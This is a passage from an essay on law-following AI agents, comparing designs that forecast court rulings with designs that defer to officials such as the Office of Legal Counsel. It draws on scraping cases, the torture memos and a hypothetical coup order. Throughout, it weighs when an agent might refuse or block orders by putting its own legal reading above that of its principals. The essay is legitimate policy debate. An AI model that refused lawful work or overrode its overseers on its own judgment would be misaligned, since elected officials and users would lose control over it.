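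Their argument is that people disagree about what they ought to do, and a central moral function of law is to settle the matter so that they can live together. People also disagree about what the law means, so somebody has to settle that too, and the settlement has to bind those who disagree with it. Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, add that we already expect people to obey the Constitution when they disagree with it morally, and that for the same reason we can expect officials to obey the Court's interpretation when they think the Court has erred. Officials who treat rulings as conclusive may make fewer mistakes over the years than officials who each act on their own view.

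Critics reply that neither the Constitution's text nor its history makes the Supreme Court its final interpreter. Abraham Lincoln refused to treat *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, as universally binding. Alexander and Schauer accept the historical point for the sake of argument, but answer that no text can establish its own authority, because even a clause that named the Court as final interpreter would need someone to interpret it.

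If they are right, a prison pharmacy agent has a good reason to follow *Estelle* even if it thinks the justices misread the Eighth Amendment. The argument gives much less support to following a forecast, because nothing is settled until a court rules. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent might forecast opposite rulings about the same lease, and each could act faithfully on its own forecast without resolving the dispute. If both agents run on the same model, they will probably agree, but their agreement comes from the developer rather than a judge.

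### The Erie guess and what a forecast must leave out

American federal judges already make such predictions. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the judge applies state law, under a rule from *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). If the state's own decisions leave a point open, the judge makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. That court can reject the guess in a later case, and federal judges will then follow its ruling. Many states also let a federal judge send the question to their highest court and wait for an answer, an option AI agents don't have.

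O'Keefe and colleagues use the Erie guess to show that a legal forecast must ignore some factors that could affect the outcome. They cite law professor Stephen Sachs's remark that a judge could not properly base the guess on the fact that the swing justice is easily bribed. Likewise, an agent must not count its own power to bribe or intimidate judges and jurors, hide evidence, commit perjury or talk the president into a pardon. These can change what happens to the wrongdoer without making the act lawful. If they did count, the agents best able to corrupt a court would have the most legal freedom, and an agent could make a crime "legal" by planning a second crime to cover it up.

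The agent therefore has to predict what an honest court would decide if it knew all the relevant facts, including those the principal would prefer to hide. It also has to predict how the court would rule on whether the conduct was legal, because an agent that predicted only who would win would treat a dismissal on other grounds as permission. For example, a judge may dismiss a prisoner's suit because the warden is immune or because the prisoner filed too late, without deciding whether the warden broke the law.

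Lawful influences on judges are harder to deal with. Holmes thought that behind the logic of an opinion lies a judgment about competing policies, which is often "inarticulate and unconscious". A forecaster that ignored those judgments would be less accurate. But if the local judges distrust tenants, an accurate forecast will also reflect that distrust, even though it breaks no law. To leave it out, the agent or its developer must decide which influences count as proper legal reasons, which is the sort of legal judgment the design was supposed to leave to courts.

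### A threshold set by the stakes

Under a prediction design, the agent estimates the probability that an honest, fully informed court would find an act unlawful, and acts only if that probability is below a threshold that depends on the stakes. O'Keefe and colleagues don't specify how much risk is acceptable, but decision theory gives one way to set the threshold. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the act is unlawful, *H* the harm done if the agent goes ahead with an unlawful act, and *B* the benefit lost if it declines a lawful one. Going ahead is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B* / (*B* + *H*).

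For example, an agent that manages flats might have to decide whether to charge a tenant a $40 late fee. Declining a lawful fee costs the landlord $40. The agent's designers put the harm of an unlawful fee at $160, counting the tenant's money and the trouble of getting it back. The agent should therefore decline the fee if it predicts a more than 20% chance (40 / 200) that a court would find it unlawful.

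The agent reads the housing statute and is 90% confident that it allows the fee. Acting on its own judgment, it would see a 10% risk and charge the tenant. But the lower courts in its state have recently started to read the statute more strictly. The agent thinks a court would be 75% likely to follow them. It puts the chance that the court would find this fee unlawful at 90% if the court follows them and 10% if it does not. The overall chance that a court would find the fee unlawful is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 70%, so under a prediction design the agent does not charge the fee.

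In the reverse case, the agent is 90% sure that the statute forbids the fee, but the state's highest court upheld an identical fee last year, and the agent sees only a 3% chance that the court would now rule differently. Under a prediction design, the agent charges the fee even though it believes the court misread the law. Alexander and Schauer would see nothing wrong with this, and lower-court judges do much the same whenever they apply a precedent they dislike.

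The threshold falls as the harm from an unlawful act rises. If an unlawful eviction does 50 times as much harm as delaying a lawful one, the agent should evict only when the risk is below about 2%. The formula assumes that declining is lawful, which isn't always true of an agent that hands out medicine or pays benefits. It also allows a big enough benefit to outweigh almost any risk of illegality, so a designer would want a fixed limit on the risk for killing or torture. If *H* counts only harm to the principal, the agent is an AI henchman again. Someone also has to choose these numbers without a court's approval.

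### hiQ v. LinkedIn

The dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn over web scraping shows what a forecasting agent would have had to follow. Scraping means using software to copy web pages. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. On May 23, 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing its User Agreement and several laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". hiQ sued two weeks later.

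In a hypothetical case, a competitor of hiQ that has a LinkedIn account receives a similar letter and asks a law-following agent to scrape public profiles without logging in. The agent's threshold is 20%. The example below uses real rulings and illustrative probabilities.

The trial judge sided with hiQ in 2017, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, affirmed the order in September 2019. According to Justia's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), LinkedIn had to withdraw its letter and remove the barriers that kept hiQ from public profiles. The order protected only hiQ, and it did not settle whether scraping was legal, because it was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the order, so the company had to raise only "serious questions" about the law, not prove that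 it was right.

In September 2019 the competitor's agent might therefore have lowered its estimate of the CFAA risk from 50% to 25%. But LinkedIn could still have sued for trespass to chattels (interference with its property, here its servers) or for breach of the User Agreement. If the trespass claim had a 20% chance of success and the contract claim 40%, and we assume for simplicity that all three claims are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 64%. Even without the contract claim it is 40%. The agent should have declined to scrape, even though the scraper in the leading case had just won.

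In June 2021 the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which had just read another part of the CFAA narrowly. An agent that only counted precedents would have raised its estimate of the legal risk of scraping that day, because the best precedent in favor of scraping was gone. If it had read *Van Buren*, it would have noticed that the reasoning favored scrapers, since the Court asked whether the gates to a computer were up or down for a given user, and a public web page has no gate.

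In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit said in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* that collecting data open to the public is likely not access "without authorization". The agent could then have cut its CFAA estimate to 10%. But the judges also wrote that companies whose data others scrape may still be able to sue for trespass, and they listed earlier decisions on both sides of that question. The answer was still no, because with the trespass risk still at 20%, the combined risk was 28% without the contract claim and about 57% with it.

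An agent working for hiQ itself would have been in a different position, because an injunction stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles. The trial judge dissolved the injunction in August 2022 because hiQ no longer had a running business. That autumn, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who created false accounts on its instructions (Neuburger, 2022, *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*). The judge did not hold hiQ liable for the scraping, because a jury might have found that LinkedIn had given up its rights by tolerating hiQ for years. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), reported more simply that LinkedIn had won on the contract claim. An agent that relied on the post would have missed a defence that could matter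 to its principal.

A competitor that LinkedIn had never tolerated could hardly use that defence, so its agent should have raised the contract risk to perhaps 80%. Whether this risk alone required the agent to refuse depends on whether a breach of contract counts as breaking the law. Contract law is not among the areas that matter most to O'Keefe and colleagues, and Holmes would have said that the company was free to break the agreement and pay the damages. Predicting how the court would rule on the contract does not settle whether a breach should count, so the designer has to decide.

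The case ended in December 2022 with hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's joint *Stipulation* (2022), in which hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated scraping, whether logged in or not. hiQ also agreed that LinkedIn had established liability for trespass. The court approved the terms two days later. But Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that the parties had agreed on these conclusions and the court had not found them, so they have no value as precedent. A forecasting agent should hardly have changed its estimates, though a model could easily mistake the text for a ruling that scraping is trespass.

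The same statute later came up in a case about Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the nearest precedent, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that Facebook could revoke the access of a company called Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, a trial judge found that Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

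A careful agent in Comet's position would probably have refused to shop on Amazon in March and resumed in August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the question one of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had answered it, and notes that the court ruled on the facts presented. Even a well-made forecast about such a question can prove wrong within months.

### When it is unclear which court to forecast

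Some rules never reach a court and are usually interpreted by the executive branch's own lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues regard these rules as perhaps the most important practical limitation of the design. A developer could tell the agent to imagine that a court had agreed to hear the question. But with no rulings to go on, the agent would have to work out the best answer itself and attribute it to the imagined court.

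Other questions could go to courts in several countries, which leaves it unclear whose decision the agent should predict. An agent may run on a server in Ireland for a company in Texas and affect a customer in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including where the system operates and where its servers, its developer, its user and the people it affects are located. They suggest that developers could give agents location data and up-to-date databases of local law. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose which law applies, and they leave that question open.

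If a Texan court is 5% likely to find an act unlawful and a Brazilian court is 65% likely to, averaging does not help, because the mean of 35% describes neither court. Requiring the agent to satisfy every court with a possible claim would give the strictest country a veto over conduct everywhere. If the agent's principal could choose the court, the agent would soon be governed by the most lenient one available. Lawyers have rules for such conflicts, but courts in different countries apply different versions of them, so the agent must first predict which court's version will be used to choose the applicable law.

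### Captured courts

Holmes remarked that his method of predicting decisions would work just as well if every decision needed the approval of a despotic emperor "with a whimsical turn of mind". That is useful to a lawyer who wants to keep a client out of prison, but it is a serious weakness for a law-following agent in government, because the agent's main purpose is to stop people from abusing state power.

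The requirement of an honest court gives some protection, since it excludes judges who rule for the government because of threats or money. But governments can also capture courts through appointments. Suppose a nine-member court has upheld limits on presidential power by six votes to three, and the president replaces three of the six with people who sincerely reject those limits. No one was bribed, but the expected vote is now six to three against the limits. Human officials would adjust slowly, and some would resign or stall. Agents that predict rulings would all change their conduct on the day the new judges took their seats, before the court had heard a case.

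A developer could tell agents to stop forecasting a captured court, but someone must still decide when a court no longer deserves obedience. If the developer decides, a private company is choosing which of a country's judges its agents should obey. Agents could instead forecast the court as it stood on some earlier date, but they would also ignore legitimate changes, such as appointments after an ordinary election. Alexander and Schauer's argument is also weaker for a captured court. If officials should follow a court because this leads to fewer mistakes over time, they have less reason to follow it as its own mistakes become more frequent and more serious.

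### Judges cannot forecast themselves

Hart objected that prediction makes no sense for a judge, who isn't trying to guess her own decision when she asks what the law requires. Alexander and Schauer accept this. They think that "the Constitution is what the judges say it is" is a good attitude for other officials to have towards the Supreme Court, but that it cannot explain what lawyers are doing when they argue before that Court. Many people in a legal system can rely on predicting what courts will decide only if some people in it still reason about what the law means.

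This does not count against an agent that carries out orders, because such an agent is not a judge. It does matter if the agent's forecasts start to influence court decisions, most obviously where judges themselves use similar models. Forecasts can also influence decisions by changing how people ordinarily behave. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which jurors deciding whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and benefit. If millions of agents forecast that courts don't require a certain safety check, few people will carry it out. Jurors will then see that hardly anyone does, and the forecast will come true without any court having considered whether the check was worth its cost.

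### Losing the test cases

Many of the disputes through which courts develop the law start when someone takes a legal risk. In the scraping dispute, the Ninth Circuit had a case to decide because hiQ had been copying profiles for years. If an act has a 50% chance of being unlawful because no court has ruled on it, and every agent refuses acts with more than a 20% chance, nobody will have anything to sue over. No court will then rule, and the chance will stay at 50%. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bart Custers, who argues that perfect enforcement by technology impedes the development of legal systems.

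A defender of the design can answer that hiQ was the plaintiff and sued for a declaration of its rights, which people can often do without breaking the law first. An agent could refuse to scrape and offer to draft the complaint. This would allow some test cases to go ahead, but American federal courts do not answer hypothetical questions. hiQ could show a real injury because its business already depended on the data. A company whose agent had refused to scrape from the start would have found that harder to show.

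Courts also reconsider settled law only when someone asks them to. In 1892 Homer Plessy sat in a whites-only railway carriage in Louisiana to challenge the state's segregation law. He lost in the Supreme Court four years later, and for decades afterwards anyone accurately predicting the courts' decisions would have said that segregation was lawful. Lawyers kept bringing cases, and in 1954 they persuaded the Court to reject segregation in public schools. If every school official and railway conductor had been a forecasting agent, each would have enforced segregation until a court ruled against it. The campaigners would have had to rely entirely on people willing to act against the forecast.

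### What a forecast borrows

An agent that only predicts how a court would rule gives the person who would lose little reasoning to dispute. The workshop proceedings list judgment prediction among the crucial tasks for law-following AI, but they add that explanation is also crucial to the legal system. A tenant who is told that a court would probably side with her landlord doesn't learn which of her arguments failed. She could argue that the statute means something else, but the agent can agree with her and still predict that she would lose.

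A hearing can also turn up facts that a forecaster doesn't have. In hiQ's case, the evidence included 2014 emails in which LinkedIn employees wondered whether hiQ was scraping the site. LinkedIn had also let its staff attend hiQ's conferences. Those facts might have defeated the contract claim, but an outside agent forecasting the case in 2017 would not have had the emails. A forecast also doesn't bind the parties to a dispute. The trial judge's order made LinkedIn withdraw its letter and open its public pages, which a forecast could not have done.

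## The view that an agent should defer to officials who interpret the law

An AI agent designed to defer accepts the legal conclusions of a named human office or lawyer. For an agent working for the US government, the obvious choice is the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose legal opinions executive officials treat as binding. If OLC has concluded that an act is lawful, the agent treats it as lawful, even if the agent reads the statute differently or expects that a court would.

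Deferring to officials suits rules that never reach a court, which an agent that forecasts rulings handles badly. In July 2026, for example, government lawyers concluded that officials could use TikTok on government devices again. A statute bans the app from those devices if it comes from the Chinese company ByteDance or an entity that ByteDance owns, and ByteDance still holds 19.9% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt thinks the ban still applies on a plain reading. A court may never settle the question, because it is hard to think of anyone who could show an injury and sue. An agent that manages government phones would still have to decide whether to install the app.

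### Who interprets the law inside the American government

More than 20,000 lawyers advise the executive branch, and judges never review most of what it does, according to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He can't do that without deciding what they mean, so his interpretations bind everyone who works under him. Presidents usually delegate this work to the attorney general, who by custom delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Lawyers in other agencies follow OLC's opinions, which the president can overrule but rarely does.

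Like a court, OLC answers disputed questions in writing, gives reasons and generally follows its past opinions. But nobody argues the other side before it, the people affected often never learn that it has ruled, and the president can fire its head at will. It also often rules on the president's own powers. *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) discusses an opinion that executive privilege, which lets presidents withhold information from Congress, may cover a president's communications with private advisers. Congress reads its own powers differently, but officials follow OLC's answer.

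The office's written guidelines commit it to giving its best understanding of the law rather than defending whatever the administration wants to do. They also allow it to help the president pursue his objectives lawfully. Bauer, in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, links this "best view" standard to an ideal of independent legal advice that took hold under President Carter, after Watergate. He questions whether that standard is right for lawyers in a national security crisis. A designer who tells an agent to trust OLC is relying on a standard that lawyers with experience of the system dispute.

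The designer must also decide whom the agent should follow when the president and OLC disagree. In 2011, OLC advised that President Obama could start bombing Libya without asking Congress. Goldsmith's *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering* describes the harder problem that followed under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute that generally requires a president to end military operations after 60 days unless Congress approves them. OLC's acting head thought that the limit applied. Obama preferred the view of his White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, who argued that the air campaign did not amount to "hostilities", and the operation went on. An agent told to follow OLC rather than the president would have stopped supporting it on the sixtieth day.

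In February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies", that makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States unless the president authorizes it or the attorney general does so in writing. The order also applies to independent agencies, which the White House had supervised less closely.

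The essay in Executive Functions accepts that this rule fits the traditional arrangement, but objects that the administration removed the detached legal advice that used to come before a president's decision. White House lawyers took over questions that OLC would normally have vetted, and the president's order on birthright citizenship contradicted an earlier OLC opinion. If a president can make an act lawful by declaring it so, without consulting the law, then an agent that defers to him isn't following the law in any useful sense.

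The order's wording doesn't directly apply to an AI agent, because an agent is not an employee. But the officials who buy agents and write their instructions are employees. An official who set up an agent to reject the attorney general's interpretations would have to justify that decision.

### The case for deference

Suppose a new president is elected after promising to open federal land to wind farms. The attorney general concludes that an ambiguous land statute allows it. The Interior Department's AI agents read the statute the other way and refuse to process the permits. Nobody elected these agents or the company that trained them. The policy would fail even though no court had ruled against it and Congress had not changed the law.

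Under a deference design, the permits go out and an identifiable official is responsible for the decision. Congress can question the attorney general, the president can dismiss her, and voters can remove the president. Voters have no comparable way to respond if a developer trains an agent that misreads a land statute. A defender of deference can accept that the agent interprets the law better than the attorney general and still hold that she should decide, because a contractor's software shouldn't overrule an elected government.

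Deference also lets the government act on one interpretation at a time. Without it, if the tax authority and the prosecutors used models from different companies, one agent might tell a taxpayer that a deduction was legal while another prepared charges against him for claiming it. Alexander and Schauer's argument that law has to settle disagreements also applies inside the executive branch. Where no court has ruled, officials need another way to settle what the law means, and OLC provides one.

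Deference may also make mistakes easier to correct. An attorney general who rejects a predecessor's opinion can withdraw it, and every deferring agent can change its conduct that day. If a misreading instead comes from a model's training, officials may have trouble finding it and would need the developer's help to remove it.

Some people worry that the same efficiency would give a president too much control. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Presidents have never been able to supervise nearly three million employees, some of whom delay or quietly resist. Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo and recommendation against his preferences, including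 on questions he has never considered. Rozenshtein thinks bureaucratic slack and dissent may help protect a country from tyranny.

Agents that defer to officials would remove much of the protection that bureaucratic resistance provides on legal questions, because they would all follow an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion that human staff might have resisted. Defenders of deference can fairly reply that such resistance also blocks lawful policies that people voted for. But this matters less when the policy is to use force against the voters or their representatives, because they may not get another chance to correct the mistake.

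### May Congress require agents that refuse the president's reading?

A law-following agent in government might refuse to act on an interpretation that the president has made binding on the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute requiring such agents would intrude on the president's authority.

The argument against such a statute starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everyone who exercises that power. The Supreme Court has moved towards their view, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it struck down a limit on the president's power to fire the head of a consumer protection agency. A mandatory law-following agent could restrict the president more than an official he can't fire does. He could replace one agent with another, but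 every agent the statute allowed might refuse for the same reason.

Supporters of the statute can point out that Congress creates the departments, pays for their equipment and can make rules for the armed forces. It already requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders. Congress can also give officials duties that the president can't cancel. *Kendall v. United States* (1838) arose after Congress told the postmaster general to credit some mail contractors with whatever a Treasury official found the government owed them. He credited only part of it, and the Supreme Court made him credit the rest. The Court rejected the argument that the president's duty to see the laws executed includes a power to forbid their execution.

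*Kendall* is most useful as a precedent when the duty is plain, as it was for the postmaster general, who had to enter a sum in a ledger. Congress could probably require a payments agent to refuse to spend money that no statute had appropriated. A requirement to refuse anything the agent considers illegal is harder to defend, because the agent would then decide contested questions that the president normally decides for the executive branch. An agent applying the Insurrection Act, for example, would have to interpret a broad and disputed statute.

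The constitutional objection also becomes stronger as agents replace government staff. If a law-following agent refuses to draft an order, the president loses only some time when a human lawyer can draft it instead, but the refusal could stop the president from acting at all if agents have replaced the lawyers, pilots and clerks. The reason for having law-following agents becomes stronger too, because fewer people are left who could refuse.

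Rozenshtein suggests that courts could read Article II as allowing Congress to regulate AI in the executive branch. But he expects that a president would veto such a law, or interpret it so narrowly that it had little effect. The law would do little to restrain AI agents that deferred to the president's interpretation of it.

This dispute rests on an older one about departmentalism, the view that each branch of government may interpret the Constitution for itself. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* sets out both sides. The legal scholar Michael Stokes Paulsen argues that the executive and the courts have equal authority to interpret the Constitution, while Alexander and Schauer defend the supremacy of the courts. The executive branch has claimed an "independent constitutional obligation to interpret and apply the Constitution", and the Supreme Court has acknowledged that obligation.

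Departmentalism lets each branch interpret the Constitution for itself, so Congress has the same freedom as the president. Congress can decide that it has the power to regulate the government's agents, the president can disagree, and the theory does not determine whose interpretation prevails. Under judicial supremacy, the Supreme Court would settle whether a statute regulating the agents was valid, but the agents would still need a rule for the many questions no court had decided. Neither theory treats a company's model as a branch of government with its own interpretive authority, so an agent that refuses to follow a president's interpretation needs authority from a statute, a court or the Constitution itself.

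### The interrogation memos

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA wanted to use harsh methods, including waterboarding, on prisoners it suspected of terrorism. In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning. A federal statute makes it a crime to torture people outside the United States. The CIA asked for legal advice, and on August 1, 2002, OLC wrote two memos.

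One memo interpreted the statute, which defines torture as inflicting "severe" pain or suffering. OLC's lawyers concluded that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death, a comparison they took from statutes about emergency medical care. They added that Congress could not apply the ban to interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. The other memo approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom CIA interrogators waterboarded at least 83 times that month.

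In *True Believers at Law*, Margulies blames the lawyers' ideology. They saw many legal constraints as "lawfare", a way for America's enemies to use law as a weapon, and built a theory on that idea while neglecting context. In Margulies's view, they overlooked how legal limits can strengthen a government by protecting its reputation and other long-term interests. These memos would have been harder for an agent to guard against than a forged memo or a bribed official, because they were authentic and written by lawyers in the proper office.

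An agent that deferred to OLC would have helped run the programme. It might have drafted the cables that authorised each session, or arranged the flights that moved prisoners between secret sites. It would also have carried on in jobs where some people resisted. FBI agents withdrew from Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The Defense Department had approved its own list of harsh methods, and the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, objected until the defence secretary suspended them in January 2003.

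The history also gives some support to deference. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in late 2003, concluded that the statutory memo was badly wrong and withdrew it in June 2004, shortly after it leaked. In January 2009, President Obama ordered officials not to rely on OLC's interrogation opinions from the previous administration. If AI agents had been doing the work, that order would have changed their conduct everywhere at once. OLC has also refused presidents. In March 2004, Goldsmith and other Justice Department officials would not approve part of a secret surveillance programme. President Bush at first renewed it without their approval, then agreed to changes after several of them prepared to resign.

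But correction took years. The opinion that replaced the withdrawn memo in December 2004 dropped the comparison with organ failure but said that the techniques OLC had already approved remained lawful. Secrecy made the mistake hard for outsiders to find. The accountability that the deference design relies on was also weak. Prosecutors decided not to charge interrogators who had followed the legal advice in good faith. The Justice Department's ethics office found that the memos' main authors had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced the finding to poor judgment, and the lawyers kept their licences.

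An agent with its own legal judgment might have done better, because American courts and military tribunals had treated forms of water torture as crimes for a century. It would still have depended on OLC and the CIA for facts, such as how the technique affected prisoners. A forecasting agent would have had little evidence to use, since no court was reviewing the programme. The episode shows that authentic advice from the right office can authorise extreme cruelty, but it is one failure by an office that has issued thousands of opinions, so it can't show how often OLC gets the law wrong.

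### A general, a memo and the Capitol

Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, poses the problem through an invented case in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, published in October. General Rennick commands an armoured corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI system that can direct all of them without any soldier's physical involvement. He tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to send the corps to Washington and secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. He also orders it to jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

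In a second version, the general supports his order with an OLC memo, which verified channels confirm is authentic. The memo concludes that the Insurrection Act allows him to send the corps. The AI judges the memo's reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It also doesn't know that OLC's newly appointed head is a known associate of the general.

If the AI obeys, it may help with a coup that the Supreme Court would regard as illegal. If it refuses, it puts its own legal judgment above that of a legitimate human authority. Davidson describes this dilemma but offers no solution.

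Under an own-judgment design, the AI refuses, which is the right result here. But the design gives the same authority to an AI that reasons badly. In 1957, President Eisenhower used the statutes now known as the Insurrection Act to send paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor had obstructed a court order to desegregate a school. Many Southern politicians called the deployment illegal. An agent trained to share their view of federal power would have kept the troops at their base, as confidently as the AI stops Rennick.

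Under a prediction design, the AI predicts how an honest and fully informed court would rule. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president and requires him to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, so a general who acts without the president would almost certainly lose in court. If the president has invoked the Act, the ruling is much harder to predict, because the Supreme Court held in 1827, under an earlier version of the law, that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists. Courts have deferred to presidents on such questions ever since, within limits.

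The stakes would make the AI cautious. If joining a coup would do 1,000 times as much harm as delaying a lawful deployment, the threshold formula gives an acceptable risk of about 0.1%. Few disputed deployments would carry a risk that low. Delay can also do great harm, as on January 6, 2021, when the National Guard took more than three hours to reach the Capitol after the Capitol Police chief asked for help. If a mob already inside lowers the harm ratio to 20 to 1, the acceptable risk rises to just under 5%.

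An AI designed to defer strictly accepts the memo and sends the corps. The memo's unsound reasoning and the OLC head's connection to the general should have stopped it, but they are either irrelevant under its rules or unknown to it. Anyone planning a coup would therefore only need to win over OLC first.

A more careful design would have the AI defer to officials on questions of law but not on questions of fact. OLC can tell the AI what the Insurrection Act allows, but its opinion is not evidence that the president has invoked the Act, and it does not give a general the president's powers. The AI could accept every legal conclusion in the memo and still ask for the president's order and the proclamation. That would stop Rennick if he were acting alone. It would fail if OLC's lawyers also wrote that no proclamation was necessary, or if the president were part of the plot.

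The AI could also treat the memo as evidence, but not as final. Suppose that before seeing the memo it puts the chance that the deployment is lawful at 5%. It estimates that an honest OLC would approve 90% of lawful deployments like this one and 3% of unlawful ones. The memo is then 30 times as likely if the deployment is lawful, and the AI's estimate rises from 5% to about 61%. But if there is a one in five chance that OLC has been captured and would approve anything, the memo is only about four times as likely if the deployment is lawful, and the estimate rises to only 18%.

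These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the memo's value depends on the office's independence. An AI that weighs the memo this way has to judge whether the Justice Department is still honest. Many people would reasonably be uneasy about a company's model making that judgment about an elected government. The deference design avoids the judgment by assuming the office is honest.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

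In 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits on a military AI system. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that the company relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

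In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

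The phrase "any lawful use" leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice the department's own lawyers would decide first, subject to OLC and the president. This matters for surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for location data bought from commercial brokers. Under an "any lawful use" contract, an agency with that view could ask an AI system to analyse the movements of millions of Americans and regard the request as lawful.

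Anthropic's prohibitions did not depend on this question, because they ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons whether or not the law allowed them. The company had chosen these limits itself, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider such limits less legitimate than those set by law. A law-following agent that refused only illegal surveillance would be consistent with the words "any lawful use". But if the agent disagreed with the department's lawyers about *Carpenter*, the department might still object that it was refusing a lawful order.

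People who favour deference can defend the department's position by arguing that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier who wants tighter limits should persuade Congress. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a supplier is free to decline work, and that the department could have bought from someone else without labelling the company a security risk. Neither argument settles whether the department's lawyers read surveillance law correctly.

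Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the president and the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

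After the September ruling, the exclusion under that law stood, and Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The court decided whether the department could exclude a supplier, but not which kinds of surveillance or autonomous weapons are lawful, or whether an AI system may refuse an order that the department's lawyers have approved.

### Deference with exceptions

One compromise is for the agent to accept official legal advice unless an order is manifestly unlawful, which is the standard soldiers follow. Under this standard, the agent would install TikTok and process the wind farm permits. But a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can make an order to seize the Capitol appear lawful, just as a president can by citing the Insurrection Act.

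A legislature could deal with this by listing acts that no legal memo can authorise, such as torturing a prisoner or jamming Congress's communications. The list would work best for acts that are wrong in almost any circumstances. Sending troops to the Capitol does not belong on it, because the troops may be there to protect Congress. The legislature would have to write the list, because if the developer wrote it, the developer would be choosing which of the president's powers its agents recognised.

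Requiring approval from several offices would make the process harder to capture, but less so if one president can fill them all. Suppose an agent needs approval from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Defense Department's general counsel and a senior military lawyer, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unlawful order. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one unlawful order in 1,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that the president has filled all three posts with loyalists who will approve anything, the chance that an unlawful order gets through rises to about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. That possibility is not remote, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025.

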